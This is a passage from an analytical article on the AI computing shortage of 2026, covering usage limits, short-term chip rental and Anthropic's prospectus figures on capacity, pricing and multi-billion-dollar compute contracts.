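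Free users are the first to lose access. They have five-hour and weekly limits, get no priority and were not eligible for the November resets. OpenAI told its investors that more computing capacity lets it serve hundreds of millions of people who might otherwise have no access, and contrasted this with Anthropic's reliance on paid plans. OpenAI was promoting its own strategy, but free service needs chips that could be used to earn money elsewhere.

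Small companies can rarely sign contracts years ahead, so they depend more on short-term rental, where prices have risen most, and on the priorities of larger suppliers. Even Anthropic warns that cloud companies could favour their own AI products in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. When GitHub paused sign-ups, existing customers kept their service while new ones had to wait.

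Tasks with long contexts take up a disproportionate share of the hardware. A developer can discourage them by charging for each input token or by counting them heavily against a subscriber's limit. This affects agents more than chat users, because agents' contexts grow with every step.

Anthropic, at least, has protected its research well. It spent two-thirds of its computing budget on research and internal use in the first half of 2026, while it restricted customers. Academic researchers and start-ups lack this protection because they usually have to outbid commercial users for the same chips.

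Epoch AI expects a lasting shortage to raise the price of the largest models. These would go mainly to valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models. They might notice little difference, because small models improve quickly. Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026 partly fit this. According to Soha, Opus 5.5 matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and Haiku 5.5 is a small model for high-volume tasks. But Anthropic used some of the saving to cut prices, and a company has less reason to do that when it has more customers than it can serve. It may have been trying to win back customers from OpenAI.

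### A checklist for one developer

Anthropic is a better subject than OpenAI for late 2026, because its prospectus gives recent figures for computing, revenue and contracts.

| Question | Evidence in the second half of 2026 | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pay extra to get chips quickly? | $5.0 billion of dearer short-term computing in the third quarter | Capacity |
| Does it restrict paying customers? | Yes, but it has raised weekly limits and removed some five-hour caps | Capacity, easing |
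| Does it restrict only busy hours? | It did in spring; the autumn changes suggest more room at the peak | Capacity at peak hours |
| Does it cut prices? | Yes, while saying that it preserved its margins | Unclear |
| Is its growth slowing? | From 147% to 45% a quarter | Either |
| Could it move chips from other work? | About two-thirds of computing went to research and internal use | Its own priorities |
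| Will more chips arrive soon? | SpaceX's full capacity was due in December | Demand, if growth stays slow |

The first answer is the most convincing, because Anthropic was paying for extra capacity it would not have needed if its existing chips were enough. Some of that capacity may have gone to research, but the prospectus also says that customers wanted more than the company could supply. More chips would therefore probably have led to more Claude agents in use through September 2026.

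The answer could change in 2027. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's capacity into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Zvi lists another $252 billion of contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's customers have made no similar promise. If this capacity grew faster than demand, Anthropic would have spare chips that cost almost the same whether or not it used them. It would probably stop renting short-term capacity first, then relax its usage limits and cut prices by more than its costs had fallen.
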